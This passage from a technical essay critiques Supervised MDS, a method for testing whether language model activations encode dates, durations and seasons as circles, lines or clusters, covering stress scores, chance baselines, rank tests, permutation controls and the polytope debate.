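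When activations predict the target positions imperfectly, least squares systematically makes the projection smaller than the target, because moving the projected points towards the average reduces the squared error. If a linear map can account for 80 per cent of the variance in the coordinates of a circle, the average projected position for each date lies at about 80 per cent of the target radius. This shrinkage minimises the squared error, but it makes nearly every distance too short. Those errors add to the stress because Tiblias and colleagues don't rescale the projection before scoring it.

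The proxy makes it easier to compare thousands of fits, because with the regression the same data and the same α always give the same score for a template such as the circle. Ghojogh and colleagues explain that classical MDS has an exact solution, while metric MDS minimizes errors in the distances themselves and has to proceed by repeated adjustment. Damrich and Kobak add that the loss in metric MDS has many local minima, so the result depends on the starting positions. Minimizing a distance loss directly over W could have a similar problem.

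### What a good circular fit establishes

Because W can stretch and shear, a good circular fit shows that a circle is linearly decodable from the activations, but not that the activations themselves form one. The dates might lie on a long, thin ellipse, like the diamond of seasons above, and SMDS could still map them onto a circle.

Tiblias and colleagues say SMDS assumes that distances on the ideal shape resemble straight-line distances in the residual stream. A good fit doesn't test that assumption, because W can change the distances. They also note that the distance between two projected activations is a Mahalanobis distance, which weights differences in some directions more heavily than in others. In SMDS, the regression sets those weights to fit the template.

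Testing the raw shape requires a stricter comparison. One option is to average the activations for each date and compare the distances between those averages directly with the distances in the template. Another is to restrict the map to a projection onto perpendicular directions and a single change of scale, so that it can't stretch one direction more than another. Neither test would accept the thin diamond as a square. Both would also be harder to pass because activations contain a great deal of information unrelated to dates.

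The stricter test is necessary for claims about the actual distances between dates inside the model. Linear decodability is enough to claim that the position in the year is available to later layers in circular form, because those layers also read the residual stream through linear maps and could stretch a thin ellipse into a circle, just as W does.

W has the most freedom to stretch and shear when a concept has only a few values. If four points don't all lie in one plane, a linear map can send them to any four positions in three dimensions. The average activations of four seasons, in a space of thousands of dimensions, will almost never lie in one plane, so W can place them on a line, on a square or at the corners of a tetrahedron. This explains why six different templates all score well on the season and phase tasks, and why the only one that doesn't is the template that no set of points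 can match.

The same holds for the seven days of the week, whose averages can span six dimensions. If the prompts for each day are tightly grouped, W could even place the days around a circle in alphabetical order. The scores would then differ mainly because of noise, since when a layout requires W to magnify a weak direction, W also magnifies the random variation along it.

### How many dimensions to keep

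Tiblias and colleagues keep three dimensions (m = 3) in all their main experiments, because that is the smallest number that can represent every template on their tasks with four categories. A line needs one dimension, a semicircle or circle needs two, and four equidistant clusters need three.

They also tried 2, 4, 5 and 10 dimensions, and the scores hardly changed except for the cluster template. Stable scores are expected for shapes such as the line and the circle, because once classical MDS has enough dimensions to reproduce the template exactly, any further coordinates in Y are zero. The regression then sets the corresponding rows of W to zero, so the extra dimensions have no effect.

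Clusters are different because at most m + 1 points can be equidistant in m dimensions, so adding dimensions makes room for more equidistant clusters and reduces the error. Tiblias and colleagues write that the stress of the cluster template increases with m, but their explanation makes sense only if they mean the fit score, which is what they plot.

For seven weekdays with equal numbers of prompts, the cluster template has six equal eigenvalues, and at m = 3 SMDS keeps only three of them. This halves the average squared distance between the target positions, so the average distance is at most about 0.71 instead of 1. Stress is therefore at least (1 − 0.71)², or about 0.086, and even activations that landed exactly on the target positions could score at most about 2.5. For twelve months, the limit is about 1.5. These limits follow from the formulas, and Tiblias and colleagues do not report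 them. By comparison, their models score between 6.4 and 8.0 with the cluster template on the four seasons.

A weekday experiment at m = 3 would thus penalize clusters even if the model separated the seven days perfectly. When all six eigenvalues are equal, the choice of three dimensions is also arbitrary. If some days have more prompts than others, the larger groups tend to have larger eigenvalues, so SMDS would separate the most common days and push the others together.

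In the main study, only `date_season`, `date_temperature` and `time_of_day_phase` have four categories or fewer. On the other five time tasks, the cluster template's low score is partly due to the choice of m. That probably doesn't matter much for dates or durations, which few people would expect to form hundreds of equidistant clusters. It matters more for concepts such as weekdays, months or colours, for which separate clusters are a serious possibility. A researcher can avoid the problem by setting m to one less than the number of categories (six for weekdays) and using that value for every template, which has no drawback for lines and circles.

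### Clusters that look like rings

The plots can also mislead, because Tiblias and colleagues show only the first two dimensions of each fit. Four equidistant seasons form a regular tetrahedron, which looks like a square when viewed along the line joining the midpoints of two opposite edges. The seasons can then appear to lie on a circle, depending on which of the three tied dimensions come first.

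Damrich and Kobak studied how metric MDS places equidistant points in two dimensions. Two or three points fit exactly. In their experiments, four to seven points formed a regular polygon, and with eight or more, the best layouts had some points inside the ring. Seven categories can therefore appear as a ring even if they are unrelated.

In such a plot, the ring is poor evidence of a cycle, and the order of the points matters much more. Seven equidistant points have 360 different orders around a ring, ignoring rotations and reflections, and metric MDS favors none of them. Weekdays in calendar order would therefore be strong evidence of cyclic structure. Four seasons have only three possible orders, so the right one would appear by chance a third of the time. This argument doesn't apply to an SMDS fit with the circular template, because the regression is fitted to reproduce the order given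 by the labels.

Damrich and Kobak also found that metric MDS turns a large number of nearly equidistant points (10,000 in their example) into a disc that is densest at its edge. Noisy data with many dimensions tends to produce such a disc too, because the noise makes all the distances between points nearly equal. SMDS avoids this problem because it applies MDS only to distances between labels. Noise in the activations enters later, through the regression.

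### Running a fit

In version 1.6.6 of UKP Lab's `smds` package, a circular fit takes a few lines:

```python
from smds import SupervisedMDS

model = SupervisedMDS(
    parametrization="computed",
    manifold="circular",
    alpha=0.1,
)
model.fit(X_train, y_train)
projected = model.transform(X_test)
```

The `fit` step computes the target positions and W from the training prompts, and `transform` applies W to new activations.

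The package's examples use two dimensions, while the paper uses three. The introductory example fits the cluster template to five classes and returns two coordinates for each point, although five equidistant clusters need four dimensions. Its activations are random numbers, so it only demonstrates the commands. But someone who copied its settings to test four seasons would put the cluster template at a disadvantage it didn't have in the paper, because four equidistant clusters need three dimensions.

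The calculation is also short enough to check independently. Damrich and Kobak added classical MDS to scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine-learning library, in version 1.8 (December 2025). Scikit-learn also includes ridge regression, so readers can use it to reproduce both halves of SMDS for templates with exact layouts.

### An older method with the same name

Witten and Tibshirani (2011) introduced a different method with the same name and abbreviation, SMDS, in *Supervised multidimensional scaling for visualization, classification, and bipartite ranking*. It starts from measured dissimilarities between observations, each of which belongs to one of two classes. According to *superMDS package*, Witten's page for her R software, the aim is to find points whose distances approximate those dissimilarities, while points in the second class have higher coordinates than points in the first.

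Witten and Tibshirani used their method to plot data, to classify new observations and to rank observations so that one class tends to come above the other. They tried it on gene expression in prostate cancer and on images of handwritten digits. Their method takes the distances from the data and uses the labels only to influence the layout, whereas the Darmstadt method takes the distances entirely from the labels and uses the data in the regression. The older method also has no templates, so it can't test whether dates form a circle or a line.

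## Scoring a fit and comparing shapes

SMDS always returns a projection, even when the template is wrong or the activations contain no information about the concept. To choose between templates, a researcher needs a score for each one and an estimate of the score it would get by chance.

### Stress and the fit score

Tiblias and colleagues fit the map on some prompts and score it on others. For every pair of held-out prompts, they compare the distance p between the projected points with the template's ideal distance d. Stress is

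S = Σ(p − d)² / Σd²,

summed over all pairs. A perfect fit has a stress of 0. If every projected distance were 10 per cent too short, S would be 0.1², or 0.01. The square root of S is therefore the typical error as a share of the typical ideal distance.

The fit score is −ln S, so a higher score means a better fit. These are some of the bootstrap scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the stress worked out from them:

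| Concept and template | Fit score | S | Typical error (√S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times of day on a circle | 1.210 | 0.30 | 55% |
| Dates on a circle | 2.268 | 0.10 | 32% |
| Durations on a logarithmic line | 2.943 | 0.053 | 23% |
| Seasons in clusters | 6.846 | 0.0011 | 3% |

The difference between two fit scores depends on the ratio of their stresses. Anywhere on the scale, a shape that scores 0.69 higher than another has half the stress, and one that scores 0.1 higher has about 10 per cent less. Stress is very low near the top of the scale, so a large difference in score there can reflect a tiny difference in stress. Seasons score 6.846 as clusters and 6.550 on a semicircle, but the two stresses differ by only 0.0004.

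Joseph Kruskal's rule of thumb for judging fit, which scikit-learn's documentation quotes for a measure close to √S, rates 0.05 as good, 0.1 as fair and 0.2 as poor. The date circle, at 0.32, is worse than poor. Kruskal's rule is for layouts scored on the same data they were fitted to, while SMDS has to predict the positions of new prompts from noisy activations, so the rule is more useful as a reminder that the winning template may fit loosely than as a strict standard.

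### Stress depends on size

The stress S can exceed 1, which makes the fit score negative. Base Qwen2.5-3B scores −0.481 for `periodic` on the discrete circle, which corresponds to a stress of 1.62. A map that sent every prompt to the same point would do better, with a stress of 1 and a fit score of 0.

Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues (2025) studied this dependence on size in *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence*. They resized three layouts of the same flower measurements, one of them random. By choosing the sizes, they could rank the three in any order, even with the random layout first. To correct for this, they multiply each layout by the factor that minimizes its stress before comparing it with others.

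SMDS has the same problem, since its regression shrinks poorly predicted projections and Tiblias and colleagues don't rescale them. UKP Lab's package can compute stress with or without rescaling, and the choice can change how the shapes rank. On the first of five datasets in the lab's GPT-2 notebook, clusters score 0.491 and a twisted figure of eight scores 0.486 with rescaling (higher is better). Without rescaling, the scores are 0.247 and 0.425, so the figure of eight ranks higher.

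### From scores to a winner

Tiblias and colleagues compare templates in two rounds. The first round uses ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the prompts into ten parts, fit the map on nine and score it on the tenth, repeating this until they have tested on each part once. With 500 prompts, they fit on 450 and test on 50 each time. They run the whole procedure five times with different divisions, which gives 50 scores for each template.

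They then rank the seven templates within each split and apply two tests to the ranks. The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than they would if the order were random. If they do, the Nemenyi test checks which pairs of templates differ. Its threshold for the gap between two average ranks, for k templates and N splits, is

q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N),

where q is about 2.95 for seven templates at the 5 per cent level. With 50 splits, two templates need to be 1.27 ranks apart.

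In the first round, the leading template was statistically tied with those ranked second to fourth for most tasks. Tiblias and colleagues therefore added a bootstrap of 500 rounds. Each round draws a training set of the original size with replacement, so some prompts repeat, and the roughly 37 per cent that are left out form the test set. They ran the bootstrap on every model except the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which would have taken too much compute.

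With 500 rounds, the Nemenyi threshold falls to 0.40 ranks. In diagrams that pool 500 rounds from each of seven models, the threshold would be about 0.15. After the bootstrap, each task except `date_temperature`, which has only two values, had one template that ranked significantly above all the others.

The two rounds identify the same top shape for each task overall, as Tiblias and colleagues say, but not for every model. For dates in base Llama-3.2-3B, the top shape is the discrete circle under cross-validation but the ordinary circle under the bootstrap. The ranking can also change between analyses of the same model. In the first version of the paper, Tiblias and colleagues reported the semicircle as the best shape for dates in base Gemma, with a score of 3.166. In the published version, the best shape is the circle, with 3.142.

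### Why repetition makes small gaps significant

The bootstrap broke the ties without adding any prompts, partly because rank tests ignore the size of a lead. If the circle beat the semicircle by 0.001 in every round, its rank would be the same as if it had won by 1.0 every time. More rounds make a consistent lead easier to detect, but they don't make it larger.

The rounds also aren't independent, because they all draw on the same 500 prompts. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), an audit of studies that detect Parkinson's disease, notes that training sets overlap in repeated cross-validation, so the spread of the scores understates the uncertainty of their mean. A common remedy is the Nadeau–Bengio correction, which *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) sets out for the difference between two methods on the same splits. With R splits and a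 standard deviation of s, the usual variance of the mean difference is s²/R. The correction replaces it with

s² × (1/R + test size / training size).

For ten-fold cross-validation repeated five times, the bracket is 1/50 + 1/9 instead of 1/50, which makes the standard error about 2.6 times as large. More repetitions don't shrink the second term, so the corrected standard error never falls below a third of s, whereas the uncorrected one goes to zero.

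*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) came to a similar conclusion by experiment. It compared learning algorithms using more and more splits of the same data, and the power of the tests levelled off at a value set by the data, not by the number of splits.

The standard errors in the SMDS bootstrap are tiny for this reason. The score for the date circle in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has a standard error of 0.004 over 500 rounds, which implies that single rounds vary by about 0.004 × √500, or 0.09. Running 50,000 rounds would reduce the standard error to 0.0004 without adding any information about dates. Tiblias and colleagues treat narrow error bars as their main evidence that activations have a preferred shape. Narrow error bars show that a score is stable when these prompts are reshuffled, but not that the gap to the next template is large or would hold for a different sentence frame.

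Rank tests became popular partly because paired t-tests on cross-validation folds produce too many false positives. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of state-of-the-art performance, traces this criticism to work by Janez Demšar in 2006. But the Friedman test, a rank test, also treats each split as an independent observation, so switching to it doesn't remove the dependence between splits. *Position* adds that researchers often claim more than even an appropriate test supports.

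### One model's scores

The bootstrap scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct show how much the size of a win can vary:

| Template | `date` | `duration` | `time_of_day` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.854 | 1.866 | 0.720 |
| Log-linear | 1.225 | **2.943** | 0.599 |
| Semicircular | 2.146 | 2.103 | 0.963 |
| Log-semicircular | 1.956 | 2.345 | 0.841 |
| Circular | **2.268** | 1.865 | **1.210** |
| Discrete circular | 2.211 | 1.726 | 1.138 |
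| Cluster | 0.462 | 1.159 | 0.892 |

For durations, the logarithmic line has a clear lead. Its stress is 45 per cent lower than that of the runner-up, the log-semicircle, and 57 per cent lower than the semicircle's. Its lead over the best alternative is at least 0.42 in all seven models.

For dates, the circle's stress is only about 11 per cent lower than the semicircle's. The circle scores highest in all seven models, leading the semicircle by 0.07 to 0.23. Agreement across seven models is better evidence than 500 rounds on one model, although three of the seven are base versions of others in the group. The small, consistent lead could come from the models, or from the templates if circles score slightly higher than semicircles on any data.

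Because such close scores are common, Tiblias and colleagues suggest measures that better distinguish between shapes, larger and more varied datasets, and experiments that intervene on the activations. They also suggest that there may be no single best shape, and that models may keep several valid ones and use whichever suits the task. If so, a near-tie is a reason to form new hypotheses instead of running more rounds.

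### Shuffled labels

To test whether SMDS could produce a good score when the labels were unrelated to the prompts, Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that each prompt had the date or duration of another prompt. They then reran the best-scoring template for each task with five-fold cross-validation.

The scores fell sharply. The circle for dates dropped to 0.995 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 0.855 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 0.806 in gemma-2-2b-it. The logarithmic line for durations dropped to 0.513, 0.519 and 0.445. Clusters for seasons, which score around 7 with the true labels, dropped to between 0.86 and 1.00. The activations do contain information about these concepts, and the flexibility of the map alone can't explain scores of 2 or 3 on held-out prompts.

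For the shuffled-label control, Tiblias and colleagues list each shuffled score with its drop from the true-label score. For dates in Llama, the drop is 0.932, which implies a true-label score of 1.927. That is noticeably below the 2.268 in the bootstrap and the 2.502 in cross-validation, so the control may have used a different layer or a different fit.

They also ran a control with the linear template for the joint label of duration and start date. The true labels scored between 2.17 and 2.60 in the three models, and shuffled labels scored between 0.47 and 0.52. The reported p-value is 0.031 for each model. That is 1/32, the smallest value a one-sided Wilcoxon test can return for five pairs of scores, so it probably reflects the number of folds, which was five, rather than the size of the difference.

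The most important gap is that labels were shuffled only for the winning template. The circle's true score of 2.268 is reassuringly higher than its shuffled score of 0.995, but the shuffled score helps compare the circle with the semicircle only if the semicircle's shuffled score on the same task is also known.

### Chance levels

Tiblias and colleagues don't give a chance level for each template, but one can calculate it from the stress formula. The calculation assumes that the labels are spread evenly over their range and that the projected points land at random on a correctly sized copy of the template's shape. The projected distances then have the same distribution as the ideal distances but are unrelated to them.

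Let m be the average ideal distance and v the average squared ideal distance. For independent p and d with the same distribution, the average of (p − d)² is 2(v − m²), so

S = 2(1 − m²/v).

On a line, two random points are 1/3 apart on average, and their average squared distance is 1/6, which gives S = 2/3. The same calculation for the three main shapes gives:

| Template | m | v | S at chance | Fit score at chance |
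|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Semicircular | 0.925 | 1.189 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Circular | 1.273 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.97 |

With random distances, the circle scores more than half a point better than the line. Distances on a circle vary less, because a random pair of points is usually not far from a diameter apart. When most of the ideal distances are similar, random distances of about the right size can't be very wrong.

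The second assumption is too tidy, because a fit to shuffled labels doesn't place new prompts exactly on the shape. It places each one at a weighted sum of the target positions of the training prompts, and with shuffled labels those positions are random. The result should be a roughly bell-shaped cloud with the template's proportions, and its size depends on the penalty α and on the activations. If the cloud happens to have the size that suits it best, its stress is

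1 − (m²/v of the cloud) × (m²/v of the template).

This gives a rough upper limit for a score without any information, which one can compare with the 24 shuffled scores that Tiblias and colleagues report:

| Template | Random points on the shape | Cloud of the best size | Reported with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.24–0.52 (log-linear) |
| Semicircular | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.48–0.74 |
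| Circular | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Two clusters | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.21–0.38 |
| Four clusters | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.86–1.00 |

All 24 scores are below the limit for their template, and many are close to it. The comparison is approximate for the log-linear template, because its labels are only roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Still, the agreement suggests that the calculation is about right and that the templates have different baselines.

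### When the ranking follows the baselines

Times of day are the clearest case. At the last prompt token of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the line scores 0.720, the semicircle 0.963 and the circle 1.210. A shapeless cloud would produce the same ranking, with scores of up to 0.55, 0.75 and 1.01. The measured scores exceed these limits by 0.17, 0.21 and 0.20, so the circle has no visible advantage after accounting for its baseline.

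The shuffled control supports the same conclusion, since the true labels reduce the circle's stress by only 20 per cent from the 0.987 it scores with random labels. Tiblias and colleagues say that SMDS finds no well-organized shape at this token, but their summary table lists the circle as the best shape for the task, and it is a significant winner in the rank tests.

Dates are harder to judge because all three shapes score far above chance. The circle scores 0.122 higher than the semicircle, but its baseline is also higher, by 0.39 for random points and 0.26 for clouds. Subtracting the baselines would put the semicircle first, the line second and the circle third.

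Subtraction is crude, however, because an advantage at chance may not persist when the fit is good. Another estimate is possible when errors are small. If the map fails to explain the same small share u of the variance in every coordinate of a template, the stress is about u for a line, 0.64u for a semicircle and 0.5u for a circle. The line does worst because all of the error lies along it, whereas in two dimensions an error at right angles to the line joining two points hardly changes the distance between them. On this estimate, the circle would lead an equally well-predicted semicircle by about 0.24.

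In all seven models, the circle's lead over the semicircle is smaller than any of the three estimates of its built-in advantage. This narrow lead is therefore poor evidence that dates form a closed loop rather than an open curve, even if it is statistically significant in the rank tests.

A template's score is more informative when compared with what it would be if another template were exactly right. If the activations contained only a flat circle of evenly spread dates, the linear template would score about 1.34. If they contained only a straight line, the circular template would score about 1.14. The actual scores are well above these values, at 1.854 for the linear template and 2.268 for the circular one. The activations therefore seem to contain more than a flat circle and more than a straight line, although an uneven spread of dates could explain part of the linear template's excess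 over 1.34.

For durations, adjusting for baselines would probably increase the logarithmic line's lead, because the line has the lowest baseline of the three shapes and the shuffled logarithmic line scores only about 0.5. However, correcting for chance cannot show whether the evenly spaced logarithms in the labels produced that lead.

### A knot that beat the circle

UKP Lab's GPT-2 notebook clearly shows these mistakes, in addition to its faulty choice of tokens. It tests 14 kinds of shape for the 24 hours of the day. A trefoil knot, a closed curve that crosses over itself three times, scores highest at 0.598, while the best standard shape, the spiral, scores 0.495. A t-test gives p = 0.021, and the notebook includes a statement that the data support the knot with a "large effect".

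The spiral's score of 0.495 is the average of two spirals with different settings, one averaging 0.587 over the five datasets and the other about 0.403. The knot leads the better spiral by 0.011 and loses to it on one of the five datasets, so most of the "large effect" came from averaging the two spirals together.

In the same ranking, unordered clusters (0.472) score higher than the circle (0.452), even though the projected distances for the clusters barely correlate with the ideal ones (rank correlations of about 0.03 to 0.04). The score appears to be 1 − √S after rescaling. If so, a shapeless cloud in two dimensions would score about 0.50 against 24 clusters and 0.40 against a circle. The clusters would then be slightly below chance and the circle slightly above, so the ranking would put them in the wrong order.

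### What to report

A results table should give every template's score alongside its score with shuffled labels. The shuffled-label scores are a better baseline than the calculated chance levels because they use the actual label distribution and activations, and the same penalty.

One shuffle per template isn't enough for a significance test. *Model validation in machine learning* gives the p-value as (1 + b) / (B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles and b is the number that score at least as well as the true labels. With a single shuffle, p can't be lower than 0.5. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles, which is practical because each fit has an exact solution. Every shuffle should repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layer. Otherwise the test compares the true labels' best score across the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B with shuffled scores from only one layer.

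A very low p-value from this test shows only that the activations contain information about the labels. For a concept with few values, shuffling whole prompts also makes the test too easy to pass, since the map may be able to fit the values in any order.

The table needs a separate entry for the size of the gap between templates, preferably as a percentage of stress and for each model separately. Deciding in advance how large a gap would matter also helps. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* did this when it compared a panel of 50 genetic probes with one of 1,000, setting fixed margins for how much worse the smaller panel could be. An SMDS study could require, for instance, that the winner have at least 25 per cent less stress than any rival, a lead of about 0.29, after allowing for the shuffled scores. The logarithmic line for durations would probably pass,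 while the circle for dates would fail even without allowing for chance.

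## Checking that the shape is not produced by the fit

A template's score can be far better than those of other templates and its own shuffled scores even when the regression produced the shape. This risk is greatest for concepts with few values, because the map W can then place each value wherever the template requires. W will also map new prompts with the same values to those positions.

### When the map can put values anywhere

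Averaging the activations for each of a concept's k values gives k points. These points are affinely independent if none of them lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. Three points are affinely independent unless they lie on one line, and four are unless they lie in one plane.

Call the averages μ₁ to μₖ and their target positions t₁ to tₖ. If the averages are affinely independent, the k − 1 differences μᵢ − μ₁ are linearly independent, and a linear map can send linearly independent vectors to any vectors at all. So there is always a W with

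W(μᵢ − μ₁) = tᵢ − t₁ for every i,

and a shift then puts every average exactly on its target. The argument works for any targets, so the same averages can fit a line, a circle or a tetrahedron.

The condition can hold whenever k is at most one more than the number of entries in an activation. Activations in Llama-3.2-3B have about 3,000 entries, so the averages for seven weekdays or twelve months will almost always satisfy it.

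Testing on new prompts doesn't help if they reuse the same values. The activation for a new winter prompt is the winter average plus a part specific to that prompt. W sends the winter average to winter's target, so only the prompt-specific part causes error.

The extreme case is a concept with only two values, where the working templates differ only in size. All six score 6.306 on `date_temperature` in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Tiblias and colleagues' cross-validation results list a log-semicircle as the best shape for warm and cold in one model, but only rounding error can separate templates that tie exactly.

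With four seasons, the templates no longer tie, but they all fit. In the same model, the six templates that a set of points in space can match have scores from 6.226 to 6.846, corresponding to typical errors from 4.4 down to 3.3 per cent.

The small differences between these scores depend on how much W magnifies the variation between prompts. Suppose the four season averages are equally far apart and prompts vary by the same amount in every direction. The stress formula then gives stresses in the ratio 2 : 2.5 : 4 for clusters, an evenly spaced circle and a line, so clusters should lead the circle by 0.22 and the line by 0.69. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they lead by 0.33 and 0.54, which is roughly this pattern.

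The circle would have won if the seasons' averages were less than about three-quarters as wide in the dimension that it leaves out. The win for clusters therefore means that the seasons are fairly evenly separated relative to the noise, but four unrelated categories could be too.

Concepts with more values have fewer prompts per value, which limits what W can do. The `duration` set has about 28 distinct lengths, so 500 prompts give roughly 18 for each length, enough to estimate the averages moderately well. The 365 dates have only one or two prompts each. W could still match the training prompts by fitting each date separately, but it would then do badly on new prompts, so a good held-out score for dates requires some regularity across neighbouring days.

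### Reassigning whole values

Shuffling labels across prompts doesn't test whether the fit produced the shape. After a shuffle, the prompts under each label are a mixture of all four seasons, so the four averages nearly coincide and W has little to separate. The score drops sharply whether or not the original shape was real.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, explain a permutation test of whether the outcome is independent of the predictors in a related family of regressions. Rejecting independence is evidence that the fitted subspace predicts the outcome better than chance, but they stress that it doesn't show that any direction in the subspace corresponds to a concept.

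The right control keeps each value's prompts together and moves the value to a different place in the template. For instance, all the Wednesday prompts might take Friday's place on the circle, and all the Friday prompts might take Monday's. The activations separate the days as well as before, so the score falls only if they fit the calendar order better than the new one. Tiblias and colleagues base their shuffled control on a 2019 design by John Hewitt and Percy Liang. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared, which is closer to reassigning whole values.

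For weekdays, a researcher can try all 360 circular orders. If the calendar order scores highest, the p-value is 1/360, or about 0.003.

The ranking can clearly favour the right order even when many wrong orders fit well. Suppose the seven averages form a ring in calendar order in two dimensions and are only a fifth as wide in the others, and that prompts vary in each direction by 2 per cent of the ring's radius. The calendar order would then score about 7.7. The order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday depends entirely on the narrow dimensions, so W has to magnify them and their noise five times as much. That order would still score about 4.5, well above the 2.268 for the circle of dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so someone who tried no other order might wrongly conclude that the days form a ring in that order.

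This control can also distinguish a loop from a straight line. If the averages lay along a line from Monday to Sunday, the best circular order would run from Monday through Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday to Sunday, then back through Friday and Wednesday, and the calendar order would rank lower. A semicircle is harder to rule out, because it bends enough that the calendar order would probably still rank first.

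For a circular order, the test needs at least six values to reach the 5 per cent level. Four seasons have only three circular orders and five values have 12, while six values have 60. Twelve months have almost 20 million, so a researcher would compare the true order with a random sample, such as 999 of them. The same method would suit the `duration` set, with the 28 lengths given random places along the logarithmic line.

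Reassignment can't test clusters, because it leaves every pair the same distance apart. A control for seasons would have to change the categories themselves, for example by dividing the 365 dates at random into four made-up seasons.

### Holding out whole values

In a held-out value test, the researcher removes every prompt with one value, such as Wednesday, fits W on the rest, and projects the removed prompts. If the Wednesday prompts still land between Tuesday and Thursday, the regression can't have placed them there directly.

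The test works because the fit can adjust W to position only the values it includes. If weekdays were seven unrelated, equidistant categories, the Wednesday average would be equally far from the other six. The map with the smallest weights would then send it to the average of the other six days' target positions, which is just past the centre of the circle on the side opposite Wednesday's place. If the days formed a ring in the activations, Wednesday would land near the edge of the circle at the correct angle.

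The usual stress formula fails when all the held-out prompts are Wednesdays, because every ideal distance between them is zero and the formula divides by zero. One can instead measure distances from the held-out prompts to the other days' target positions, or record the error in angle.

What the test can show depends on the number of values:

- With 7 weekdays, one can leave out each day in turn. The result is seven errors that are not independent, so it helps to compare their average with the averages under the other 359 orders.
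- With 12 months, there is room to leave out neighbours together. Removing both December and January tests whether the loop closes, because a map fitted from February to November has to carry the two missing months into the gap.
- With 365 dates, leaving out scattered days is too easy, because 15 March can inherit its position from 14 and 16 March. At the expression token, the word "March" alone gives most of the answer. Leaving out whole months is a better test.

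Tiblias and colleagues split their prompts at random and do not describe this test or the reassignment of whole values. But some dates were missing from the training data by chance. If the labels were spread evenly over the year, about 29 per cent of held-out prompts in ten-fold cross-validation, and about 42 per cent in the bootstrap, had a date that was not in the training data. The circle of dates has therefore passed a weak version of the test. The times of day have only 96 values, so only about 1 per cent of held-out prompts in cross-validation and 4 per cent in the bootstrap would have had a time that was not in the training data.

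### The dispute over polytopes

Researchers have already argued about shapes that appear too easily. Tiblias and colleagues took their cluster template partly from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), in which Park, Choe and colleagues studied the unembedding vectors of Google's Gemma model. A model uses these vectors to score each possible next token. Park, Choe and colleagues estimated a vector for each of 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.

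They reported that a simple category such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} forms a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four, though not necessarily with equal sides. They also reported that a hierarchy appears as right angles. For example, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". More complex concepts form polytopes built from several simplices.

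Park and colleagues also proved that if the model can produce every combination of probabilities for k values, the vectors for those values form a simplex with k corners, which means they are affinely independent. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect affine independence, which is exactly the condition under which SMDS can fit any template.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, replied that the same patterns appear in random data. They published it as a blog post for the 2025 conference at which Park's group presented the work. Golechha and colleagues reran the original code with three changes:

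- They made up five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated items each. These formed simplices like those of the animals.
- They tried emotions, and found that words for joy were nearly perpendicular to sadness. They had expected opposites to point in opposite directions.
- They replaced Gemma's trained unembedding vectors with random ones, and the polytopes and right angles remained.

Their explanation for the right angles is a step called whitening, which Park's group applied before measuring angles. Whitening rescales the space so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, it can make all the token vectors perpendicular to one another. Take six such tokens, a to f, and declare a, b and c to be "bleggs". Represent a blegg by the average of its three vectors. The blegg vector is then perpendicular to the difference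 between a and a blegg, just as "animal" is to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", although the category is meaningless. (The post uses the sum instead of the average, for which this relation fails.)

Gemma has more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make every pair of token vectors exactly perpendicular. But random vectors in n dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, with a typical cosine of 1/√n. For Gemma's 2,048 dimensions that is about 0.02, so a cosine has to be closer to zero than this to be evidence about training.

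The objection to the simplices is convincing, since a handful of points in 2,048 dimensions will form a simplex unless something prevents it, but the objection to the hierarchy is less complete. A reader of the post found the new versions of the plot hard to interpret because they were unsure what the original showed about orthogonality, since "mammal" isn't perpendicular to "animal" in it. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) also compared the angles between concept vectors with distances in the WordNet hierarchy in slides for the conference talk, using shuffled vectors as a control. A match between particular angles and distances is much less likely to arise by chance than a simplex.

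*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) supports this distinction. Words close together in WordNet tend to occur together in text, and Nava and Wyart prove that this should make the main directions of variation separate broad branches before finer ones. In a small tree of organisms, one direction separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this sequence in Gemma and in word2vec, a much simpler method that turns words into vectors. The hierarchy is therefore real, but it needn't come from a special mechanism in the language model.

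Training may also push categories towards simplices. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews work on neural collapse, in which the categories of a classification network end up at the corners of a simplex in its last layer, and on similar effects in language models. So a high cluster score in SMDS is good evidence that a model separates the categories, but poor evidence of any relation among them.

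### Estimating the shape without a template

Another approach is to estimate the shape from the labelled activations themselves. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, does this with a method called the Manifold Probe. It assumes that an activation x is a sum of two parts,

x = φ(z) + η(ξ),

where z is the value of the concept and ξ is everything else about the input. The aim is to recover φ, which traces out the feature manifold as z varies. Modell also assumes that z and ξ are statistically independent.

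An ordinary probe predicts a fixed target, such as the year or the cosine of the date's angle. The Manifold Probe chooses the target as well. It looks for a function f of the concept value, weights w and a constant b that minimize

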